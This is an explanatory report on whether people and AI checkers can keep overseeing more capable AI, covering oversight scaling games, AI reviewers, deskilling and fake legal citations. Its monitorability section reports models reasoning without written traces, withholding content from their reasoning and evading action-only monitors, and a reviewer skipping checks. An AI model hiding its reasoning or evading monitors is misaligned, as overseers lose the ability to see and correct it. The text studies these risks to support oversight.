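Computer code is an especially promising target for AI review because human reviewers of scientific papers often don't read it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Several were impressed that the AI had found problems in the code behind a paper. One said a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code" to find a mistake that, if real, made the paper's core data wrong. Another thought the AI seemed correct that a check was missing, but hadn't gone through all of the code and so couldn't rule out that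 the check was somewhere else. Confirming that something is missing from code can take as long as the original search.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

These trials each tested a particular set of people and AI systems, which leaves open what will happen as AI pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by treating oversight as a game between a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. They borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

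*guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))*

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the guard's. The guard wins half the time when the gap is zero, 24% of the time when it is 200 points, and 9% of the time when it is 400.

A model that is 400 points better in general may not be 400 points better at a particular game. The researchers therefore had AI models of different abilities play four games against one another: Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer among them; a debate decided by a judge; a search for sabotage in code; and a role-play about stopping a fictional AI from escaping. More capable models were better at judging debates but no better at winning them, which is good news for oversight. In the code game, extra ability helped the saboteur more than the inspector. Stronger saboteurs produced working sabotage more often, though it was no harder to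 detect.

Engels and colleagues also considered a chain of oversight, in which a trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the rules give the guard a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. Against an opponent 400 points more able, the guard wins 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each guard keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so both steps succeed 58% of the time. If the rules favour neither side, adding the intermediate model lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

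For a general gap of 400 points, with the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for sabotaged code and 9.4% for the escape role-play. The debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. All four rates fall further as the opponent gets stronger.

The guards were all AI models, so the figures are limited evidence about people. Developers can replace an AI guard with a better one next year, but human ability stays roughly the same. In the debate trial with 507 people, human and AI judges also responded differently to the same kind of argument, which makes AI models doubtful substitutes for humans. The guards' opponents were following instructions to deceive and had no hidden goals of their own. We can reasonably conclude that oversight usually gets harder as the gap grows, but not that a human overseer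 would succeed 9% or 52% of the time.

### AI checking AI

People might keep up by using the newest AI as a checker. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models are better critics, although their own answers are also harder to criticise. An AI reviewer also doesn't get bored when errors are rare, but Lijo's experiment showed that it can still skip checks when instructed to save effort.

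The main worry is that models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes, in which case an AI reviewer will approve errors it would have made itself. Suppose two AI checkers each find 60% of errors. Together they will miss 16% if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same errors, in which case the second checker's approval adds no evidence that the work is correct.

The October 2026 debate study tested panels of AI judges, some instructed to hold a false belief about the topic. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. Seven-judge panels drawn from five models improved from 58% to 64%. Among the copies, judges in the minority were about twice as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one, while in the mixed panels they were more than twice as likely to correct a wrong answer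 as to abandon a right one. Using different models therefore seems to help more than adding judges, although even the mixed panels were far from reliable.

It can be hard to tell whether an AI reviewer of medical notes is any good. AI scribes turn a recording of a consultation into a note, which a clinician then signs. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a preprint in which a vendor evaluated an AI scribe on 385 consultations in five countries. Clinicians working without AI help found errors in 6.2% of the scribe's notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%.

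The estimate that clinicians missed the errors in about three quarters of the faulty notes holds only if the automated reviewer was right each time and used the same definition of an error as the clinicians. The vendor also had a commercial interest in the result and did not publish the instructions and other details that outsiders would need to repeat the review.

Fox and colleagues' own audit suggests that differences in definition could explain a gap of this size. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and had an AI model look for possible errors in the notes. The same model and one from another company then tried to refute each possible error. On a sample of these, changing only the reviewers' instruction from strict to lenient raised the share they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Adding the other company's model to the stricter of the two reviewers, with a third model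 to break ties, changed the share of notes with a confirmed error by only about one percentage point.

Many of the errors were still real. Even under the strict instruction, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error, and some described a physical examination that could not have taken place because the consultation was by telephone. An independent clinician reviewed 12 of the confirmed errors and agreed that all were errors. But a physician on the research team reviewed nine possible errors that the strict reviewers had rated as important and then rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine. An AI reviewer can read far more notes than a clinician, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error worth reporting, and that decision can matter more than the choice of AI.

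### Visible reasoning

People and AI monitors checking an AI agent can often also read its written reasoning, which may make a bad intention obvious before it leads to harm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended that developers invest in reading this text, but warned that it might not stay useful. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government research organisation, interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which gave a similar warning.

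By December, AISI had evidence from its own tests of new models. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

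One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down, and the longer the problems a model can solve this way, the more it could plan without a written record.

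Recent models are also better at keeping particular content out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models hold back content like this in ordinary use. In simulations, recent models evaded monitoring more often than earlier models did when the monitors saw only their actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

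Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several possible causes, some of which come from how models are trained. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. The same can happen if a grader is accidentally shown the reasoning. Developers can avoid both, and can also avoid designs in which the model reasons in numbers that people can't read.

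Models may also get better at reasoning without writing it down because they are becoming more capable in general. That cause would be much harder to avoid, and developers might have to choose between a more capable model and one whose reasoning people can still read.

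## Models and studies of whether the skill to check survives

Checking takes skill, and people keep a skill by using it. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over the ordinary work, its human operators lose the practice that prepared them for breakdowns. The company still relies on them to take over in an emergency, but they become less prepared the longer the machine runs without one.

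### A better tool and a weaker backup

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models this problem for people who check work with the help of an automated checker. The checker sometimes breaks down, and how many errors are caught then depends on unaided detection, the share that people find without it.

The model uses the two bell curves of signal detection theory again, here for sound and faulty work. Better evidence moves them further apart, and the square of the distance between them is a simple sum:

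*distance² = basic evidence + human skill + automated checker*

Basic evidence is what a person without special training could see, and counts for 0.25 in Gan and Gan's example. If the staff raise false alarms on 5% of sound work, then

*share of errors found = Φ(distance − 1.645)*

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value.

These formulas imply that extra staff skill improves detection less when the checker is good. Suppose the staff have 0.48 units of skill. One more unit would raise detection from 53% to 64% with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong checker that contributes 16.

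Skill is also expensive to maintain. The organisation has to pay for training or let people do some of the work the slow way, and in the example 15% of the skill fades in each period. An organisation that weighs these costs against the harm from missed errors will keep less skill when it has a better checker. This is where it ends up after the checker has worked for a long time:

| Checker | Skill kept | Errors found with the checker | Errors found when it first fails | Errors found ten periods later |
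|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Nobody in this example is complacent, since the managers foresee the loss of skill and the organisation bears all the harm from missed errors. The organisation lets the skill go because a working checker has only a 3% chance of being down in the next period. On average this is a good decision, because in the long run the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. During breakdowns, however, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the other.

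Those averages assume that errors are no more common during breakdowns than at other times. That assumption would be wrong if a software update both disabled the checker and introduced errors, or if an attacker waited for the checker to fail. During a breakdown, the organisation with the strong checker would miss nearly four errors in five.

An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. If it bears 30%, its staff find 23% of errors, rather than 50%, when the medium checker first fails. Paying them to be attentive at that point would not restore the skill, so people who at first only neglect to check can become unable to. Retraining can restore it, as the last column of the table shows, but only if the organisation still has a way to teach it.

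The figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real workplace. The main result also depends on the checker being a substitute for skill, but some tools instead make an expert's interpretation more valuable. Gan and Gan suggest testing people with and without the tool to find out which is the case. If the tool improves skilled people's performance more than unskilled people's, the prediction may fail.

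### The cost of keeping people ready

If a regulator required the organisation to be able to find at least half of all errors whenever the checker failed, this would add no cost with the weak or medium checker, because the organisation already keeps enough skill. With the strong checker, it would add about 15% to the combined cost of maintaining skill and missing errors, but the total would still be less than half of what it is with the weak checker.

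Finding 90% of errors without a checker requires 8.31 units of skill, more than three times the 2.46 needed to find half. Alternatively, staff could become more suspicious during a breakdown. If they accepted false alarms on 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the staff who had relied on the strong checker would immediately find about 51% of errors rather than 21.5%. The organisation could also postpone decisions until the checker was working again.

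Retraining people only after the checker fails may come too late. If skill fades by 10% each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, only 73% of the original skill will be left in the last period before the training takes effect. To have enough skill in that period, the organisation has to start with about 1.37 times as much as the work requires.

### Work gets cheaper faster than checking

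Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens across a whole economy when AI can do work more cheaply than people can check it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) They compare two costs for each task:

*cost to automate = difficulty of the task / (computing power × available knowledge)*

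*cost to check = expert's wage × time until the result is known / expert's experience*

Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. They can check the output when checking fits their budget. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment can take years to fail, and the person who approved it remains responsible throughout. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. But experts also charge more. If one expert is twice as efficient as another but earns three times as much, the first expert's check costs 50% more.

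Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 60% of tasks cheaply and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. If more computing power raises AI's share to 90% while the share people can afford to check stays the same, the gap grows to 40 points. Firms have an incentive to use AI for the unchecked tasks anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear some of the harm.

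### Where future checkers come from

The share of work that people can check may even shrink, because junior staff traditionally learn by doing the routine tasks that AI now takes over. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, new experience depends on education multiplied by practice, each raised to a power that reflects its importance in the field. Without practice, people gain no new experience, however much education they have. Existing experience meanwhile fades as it does in Gan and Gan's model.

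Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where people mainly used AI to automate work. Employment was stable or growing in occupations where AI mainly assisted human judgement. This fits the theory, but the study measured employment, not the ability to check. Any shortage of experts would appear only when those young workers would have become senior.

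Experts may also make themselves unnecessary. When a lawyer corrects an AI's draft contract, the correction can become training data for a system that needs fewer corrections. Lawyers as a group might be better off withholding this knowledge, but if one won't sell it, another will. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse.

For Levy's argument, this means diligent checking can shorten the period in which checking is useful. That is no loss if the corrections make AI reliable. The danger is that AI will learn to handle familiar cases, firms will stop training people, and nobody will be ready for the unfamiliar cases that remain.

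### Whether checking has to stay expensive

The forecast of a widening gap assumes that human checking cannot get much faster. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time it takes as "fixed by biology". This is too strong, because although biology may limit how fast a person reads, some checks, such as multiplying two factors or judging one step of a debate, require very little reading.

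The claim is also partly true by definition. Once a computer can do a check, such as running a test on code, Catalini and colleagues count it as work that machines can do rather than as human checking. Human checking then includes only what nobody has yet automated, so it will always look expensive.

The assumption is more convincing for work that has no quick way to be checked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned display that let people identify wrong answers in about 15% less time, but people still accepted as many wrong answers as before. If that result is typical, better displays will not keep up with AI that produces many times more work.

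Firms could use AI to check AI, but Catalini and colleagues assume in their model that shared blind spots carry a large penalty, and they do not estimate its size. Results from the mixed panels of AI debate judges suggest that using different AI models can reduce this penalty.

Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an AI's behaviour into signals an expert can read, and AI-generated simulations for people to practise in. They also want systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight fails, and liability rules that make firms pay for the harm they cause. Better tools and more practice would lower the cost of checking in their formula, so the widening gap is best understood as a forecast of what happens if nobody invests enough in them.

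In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Catalini says that calls to restrict AI to assisting people are unlikely to survive competition. The article also advises companies to expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. Competition would pressure companies to ignore that advice too, unless liability made recklessness expensive.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

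The most discussed evidence that people lose skill when they work with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. The system was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare how well the doctors worked without it before and after its introduction.

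In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.009), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed.

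But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study periods rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustments missed. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if their early results were partly luck.

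With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had any AI. If they had simply come to depend on the system, one would expect it to make up for what they had lost. Workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection on all days, or the doctors may have searched less carefully even when the AI was on. The gap could also be chance.

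Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months. He suggested that they might have changed their habits instead, in which case they could still find the adenomas but were not looking as carefully. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

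### A second test in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for lasting effects by taking the AI away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers had removed it. The study counted patients with at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more:

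| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of that size, but they don't rule out a smaller one.

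Both studies could still be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after the AI is removed. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The Norwegian study also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor might be more likely to miss.

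The results for inexperienced doctors are harder to interpret because trainees normally improve. Their colonoscopies in the final phase took place, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, so learning in that time could have hidden a loss caused by AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found that trainees taught with AI later performed better, but the study covered only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines five randomised trials, calls AI's effect on later unaided performance the priority question for research.

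Some doctors want to protect unaided skill before it is known whether AI use erodes it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. They also argued that doctors who practise one part of a task less may be paying more attention to another, and that this shift is harmless as long as they keep the skills they need when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

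### Pilots and programmers

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. Gan and Gan describe a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. An earlier review by Arthur and colleagues found that unused skills fade faster when the task is mental than when it is physical. Both results suggest that people who rely on AI could lose the skill to check it, because checking is almost entirely mental work.

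Recent practice may matter more than long experience. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. The amount of recent flying predicted the pilots' performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. Haslbeck and Hoermann did not assign pilots to fly more or less, so the result can't prove that practice made the difference. But it suggests that decades of experience may do little to preserve a senior reviewer's skill if all of that experience came before the AI.

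AI can also affect whether people acquire a skill. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, the effect of AI assistance on learning a programming library depended on how people used the AI, so some forms of assistance may preserve learning. The experiment doesn't show how quickly experienced programmers lose a skill they already have, or whether people who no longer write their own code can still check it.

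### Rules that force people to practise

Some industries require regular practice. According to Gan and Gan, a US airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the type of aircraft being flown within the previous 90 days. A licensed operator at a US nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Reactor operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to abnormal events, using a simulator where necessary.

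But a rule can require the wrong kind of practice. The pilots' rule counts takeoffs and landings, not time spent flying by hand. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because it had seen an increase in handling errors. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so.

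Gan and Gan propose that people who check AI output do a minimum amount of checking unaided, take regular tests without the AI, and work under supervision if they fall below the minimum. They would base the minimum on how many errors a person needs to be able to find, not on hours worked. This could suit a hospital or a bank, where the same staff do similar work every week and the employer can collect cases with known answers.

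With a test of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, an employer could distinguish someone who finds half of the errors from someone who finds 90%. At five minutes per case, the test would take each person nearly 17 hours, and it would still be too imprecise to detect the gradual loss of skill from one period to the next in Gan and Gan's example. An employer could combine many people's results to see whether the whole team was getting worse, but not to identify who needed training.

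Choosing test cases for AI reviewers is harder than choosing them for pilots and reactor operators. An aircraft type changes little from year to year, and engineers know many of the ways a reactor can fail. The kinds of errors an AI makes can change with every new model, so a reviewer could pass every test and still miss a new kind.

Compulsory practice could therefore preserve people's ability to check work they already understand, and to take it over themselves, as a pilot can land by hand when the autopilot fails. It could not enable them to check work beyond even the most practised experts. If a superintelligent system designed a machine that no human engineer understood, engineers would have no manual version of the job to practise.

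## Records from courts and legal practice

Levy chose law as a test of his argument. He expected that after the first scandals almost every lawyer would check an AI's citations and would stop only once the systems became accurate. He thought judges would come to rely on AI too. Court records are a good place to check what happened, because filings are public and judges who find an invented case often write about it.

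In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison similarly suspected that the first famous case would "inoculate" a lot of lawyers and other professionals against the same mistake. Willison (2025) later called that assumption naive.

### Mata v. Avianca

In the famous case of *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases*, they had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them only limited access to federal decisions. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

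On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them both for filing the fake opinions and for defending them.

### The count since 2023

Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, lists decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually fake citations. He also includes a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had grown to 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and to 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 from the United States.

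The October figures come from Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded the database and counted the entries. US entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. People who represented themselves account for more US entries than lawyers do, 885 compared with 587. The British barrister Matthew Lee (2026) found a similar pattern in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Of 100 confirmed or suspected UK incidents, 64% involved people without a lawyer and 18% involved lawyers. When Lee wrote about his first case in February 2025, he expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

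In spring 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that the flow of new decisions had levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter (*AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*). This fits the totals above fairly well. The list grew by about five entries a day both from December to May and from May to October, although some of those entries were probably older decisions that Charlotin had only just found.

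Many entries record only a warning. Vaquill counted a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers and a payment (a fine or the other side's legal fees) in 158. The median payment was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon family's dispute over a winery. The plaintiffs in that case filed three briefs over five months that together contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026).

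If checking a brief takes $300 worth of a lawyer's time, a $3,000 penalty alone makes the check worthwhile only when the lawyer has more than a one in ten chance of paying it. Damage to a lawyer's reputation should matter much more, but even that doesn't always deter lawyers from citing made-up cases. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court that he would not cite made-up cases again, then cited more of them in the next sentence.

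The same article reports an experiment that tested something close to Willison's idea of inoculation. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. Students who read the warning about summaries checked them significantly more often, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students already trusted the system's mathematics, and some said they had too little time.

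### What the count can show

Charlotin's list shows that the early scandals did not end the problem. The United States has more than a million lawyers and the list has 587 entries for them, so it can't show whether Levy was wrong about "almost every lawyer". Most could be checking every citation, or many could be filing fakes that nobody notices.

The list also grows when more people use AI and when courts check more closely. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 100,000 in the next, while the share with a fake citation falls from 2% to 1%. If courts catch 10% of the bad briefs in the first year and 30% in the second, recorded cases rise fifteenfold, from 20 to 300, even though the error rate halves. The real increase for US lawyers between 2024 and 2025 was about the same. The recent plateau is just as ambiguous. Lawyers may be checking more and AI may be inventing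 fewer cases, or judges may have tired of writing about fake citations.

Nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings contain fake citations, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The closest available figure comes from *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), which measured errors in AI drafts that no lawyer had checked or edited. The researchers gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fake or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025.

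If the errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fake at a rate of 1.23%, and a 74% chance at 6.57%. At similar rates, a few hundred recorded cases would be a tiny fraction of the fakes in lawyers' first drafts, so either lawyers remove most of them or most get through unnoticed. The figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Specialist legal tools may invent fewer cases, though Vaquill found roughly 30 to 40 US lawyer entries that named a product sold to lawyers.

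Checking also became more work over the period Liu and colleagues studied. Newer models put more citations in each document, many of them to less famous cases, which take longer to verify.

Checking whether a case exists is very easy for a lawyer with a legal database, so a lawyer who files a fake one has almost certainly neglected to check. Several have told courts that they lacked the time. People without a lawyer are often less able to check, because many don't know that AI can invent cases and they can't search the commercial databases that lawyers pay for. Canada has a free national database, but Law360 Canada still counted 80 Canadian court decisions about fictitious citations in 2025, up from seven in 2024.

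### AI errors in judges' own orders

Judges have made the same mistake. In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out misstated case outcomes and fake quotations, as ABA Journal reported in *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. An intern had used AI against their law school's rules.

The same month, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with the AI search tool Perplexity. In an explanation reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Wingate said that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that staff had published this one too early. On October 22, 2026, an appeals court threw out his later injunction in the case and reassigned it to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit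 reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* that his orders had included fabricated parties and quotations and a nonexistent case.

The best evidence on how widely judges use AI is *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), by Jaitley, Linna and colleagues. They emailed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30.0%). Fewer than 10% used AI to summarise text or audio, and two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents for filing in a case. So at the end of 2025, few judges seem to have been using AI for the summaries and drafts in Levy's forecast.

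The real figures could be higher. Fifteen judges ticked AI tools they used, then said later in the same survey that they didn't use AI in their work. Judges may also not know whether their staff use AI, and in both the New Jersey and Mississippi cases a junior member of staff had used it. About one judge in five formally banned AI in chambers, and one in four had no official policy. One judge described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI to write its own version, in which 10 of the 11 cited cases were fake.

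### Opponents as checkers

One could reply that checking caught the errors in all these cases. A lawyer who finds a fake citation in an opponent's brief can discredit the whole argument, and sometimes gets paid for finding it. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge ended a case as a sanction for one lawyer's false AI citations and ordered that lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem. A lawyer, not the court, also found the errors in Neals's opinion.

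Opponents in court gain from finding each other's mistakes, which is an advantage over an ordinary office, where nobody gains from finding a colleague's. This may help explain why people without lawyers make up so much of the record, since they often face a professional who will look up their citations. But opponents miss fakes too, and ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes several examples. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. It also refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers appeared not to have noticed the fabrications until the court raised them. Two months later, a Minnesota judge complained that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" against fictional cases.

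Lawyers used to double-check an opponent's citations mainly when they seemed off, according to Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee. That made sense when almost nobody invented cases, but it works badly against AI, whose fake citations look normal. Each lawyer is also tempted to leave the checking to somebody else, since the filer, the opponent and the judge can all assume that another of them has done it.

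In one California case, both lawyers and the trial judge failed to catch two fake case citations. A man was seeking shared custody of a dog from his former partner, and her lawyer cited the fake cases in a letter. His lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited them as real, and the judge adopted it. The man appealed, and in March 2026 the appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on fake cases. But it held that the man had lost the right to complain, because his own lawyer had failed to object and had put the cases in the proposed order. The man bore the consequences of the missed check, although he had no part in it.

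An adversarial system can therefore catch some errors that a careless lawyer lets through, but it can't fully replace that lawyer's diligence. It needs both sides to be willing and able to check. If one side has no lawyer, or nobody contests the claim, there may be no opponent to find the error. Errors that first appear in a judge's order may survive until somebody can afford an appeal. The system also moves the work of checking from the person who saved time with AI to opponents and judges, who aren't always compensated for it.

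### When the citations are real

Developers may well eliminate fabricated cases, for instance by making AI look up every citation before using it. That would remove the errors that opponents find easiest to prove. A judge can confirm in minutes that a case doesn't exist, but to show that a real case doesn't support an argument, someone has to read the case and persuade the judge of a different interpretation.

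Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed quotations that did not appear in the real decisions he cited. When he learned of this, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept his inaccurate account of the decisions. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. The quotation marks had made the error easy to prove. Without them, it would have looked like an ordinary disagreement about what the cases meant.

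AI can help with this kind of checking, but not yet reliably. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old briefs and asked AI agents to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including 83.2% of the misrepresented cases, but about 59% of the passages it flagged were false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 raised far fewer false alarms (24% of its flags) but found only 62.8% of the errors. Half of the excerpts had a planted error, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags in real filings, where errors are rarer. Many of the planted misrepresentations also got the court's decision wrong, which is easier to spot than an argument that stretches a decision slightly too far.

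US federal rules require legal arguments to be nonfrivolous, a standard that a weak argument can easily meet, so weak reasoning alone doesn't bring a fine. Lawyers who expose it in the other side's case improve their chance of winning. That incentive may be enough, because litigators have always attacked their opponents' reasoning and would continue to do so even if every citation were correct. In this respect, courts are better prepared than most workplaces for a time when AI no longer hallucinates.

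But this kind of checking depends much more on skill. As in debate between AI systems, the honest side must be able to keep up with the other, and the judge must be able to tell who is right. A person without a lawyer could look up a case on a free database, but would struggle to answer a sophisticated misreading of it. If both sides use the same AI, they may overlook the same flaw, and so may a judge who uses it for research. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a case in which both lawyers were using AI to argue.

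If AI stopped inventing cases, it would also be harder to tell whether lawyers were still checking its output. Judges write about fake cases because they are scandalous, but they reject weak arguments every day without asking whether AI wrote them. Charlotin's database would therefore gain fewer new entries even if lawyers had stopped reading the decisions they cite.

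## Records from software teams and AI agents

Court records show only the fake citations that somebody caught. Software teams leave a fuller record, because the systems that store their code keep track of every proposed change, who reviewed it, and whether anybody later undid it. Programmers have also handed more work to AI agents than most other people. Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in a large sample of business use described in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

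### Tests, reviews and prompts

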